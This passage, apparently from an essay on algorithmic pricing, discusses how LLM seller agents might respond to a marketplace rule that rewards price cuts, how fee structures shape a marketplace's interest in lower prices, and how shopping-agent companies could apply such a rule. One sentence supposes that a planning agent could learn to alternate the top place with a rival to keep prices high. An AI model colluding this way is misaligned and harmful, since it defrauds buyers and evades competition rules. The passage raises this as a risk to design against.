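Language-model agents might respond to a published rule faster than Q-learning programs, because they could read it instead of discovering it by trial and error. GPT-4 agents charged less when their prompt included a reminder that lower prices sell more. But an agent that can plan could learn to take turns in the top place with a rival, raising its price every other week to let the rival win. Other agents may ignore the reward, like the agents in Lee's experiment that seldom responded to being undercut. The rule also works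 only if buyers pay attention to the top place, and a shopping agent that compares every offer would not.

### Whether a marketplace gains from lower prices

Whether a marketplace gains from competition between sellers depends on how it charges. In Fish and colleagues' market, the two sellers together sell about 94 units at the competitive price and 73 at the monopoly price, but their revenue is almost the same, at 139 and 140. Ignoring any effect of the fee on prices, a marketplace that charged a fixed fee per unit would earn 29% more at the competitive price. One that took a percentage of revenue, as marketplaces commonly do, would earn about 1% less. In the simpler example, where the same 100 people buy at either price, a percentage fee would bring in half as much at the competitive price as at the monopoly price.

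A marketplace can still profit from lower prices if they attract shoppers from other sites. But a marketplace that gives its top places to the cheapest sellers can't also sell those places to advertisers, and one that sells its own goods may prefer high prices, as the FTC alleges Amazon did with its Nessie pricing algorithm. An authority would probably have to order such marketplaces to change their rankings, for instance after a UK market investigation.

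No marketplace controls the ranking when shops sell through their own websites. The companies that supply shopping agents could apply a similar rule by tracking which shops cut their prices and having their agents check those shops first. A company that earns a percentage of each sale would face the same conflict as a marketplace, while one paid by subscription would have more reason to try the rule.
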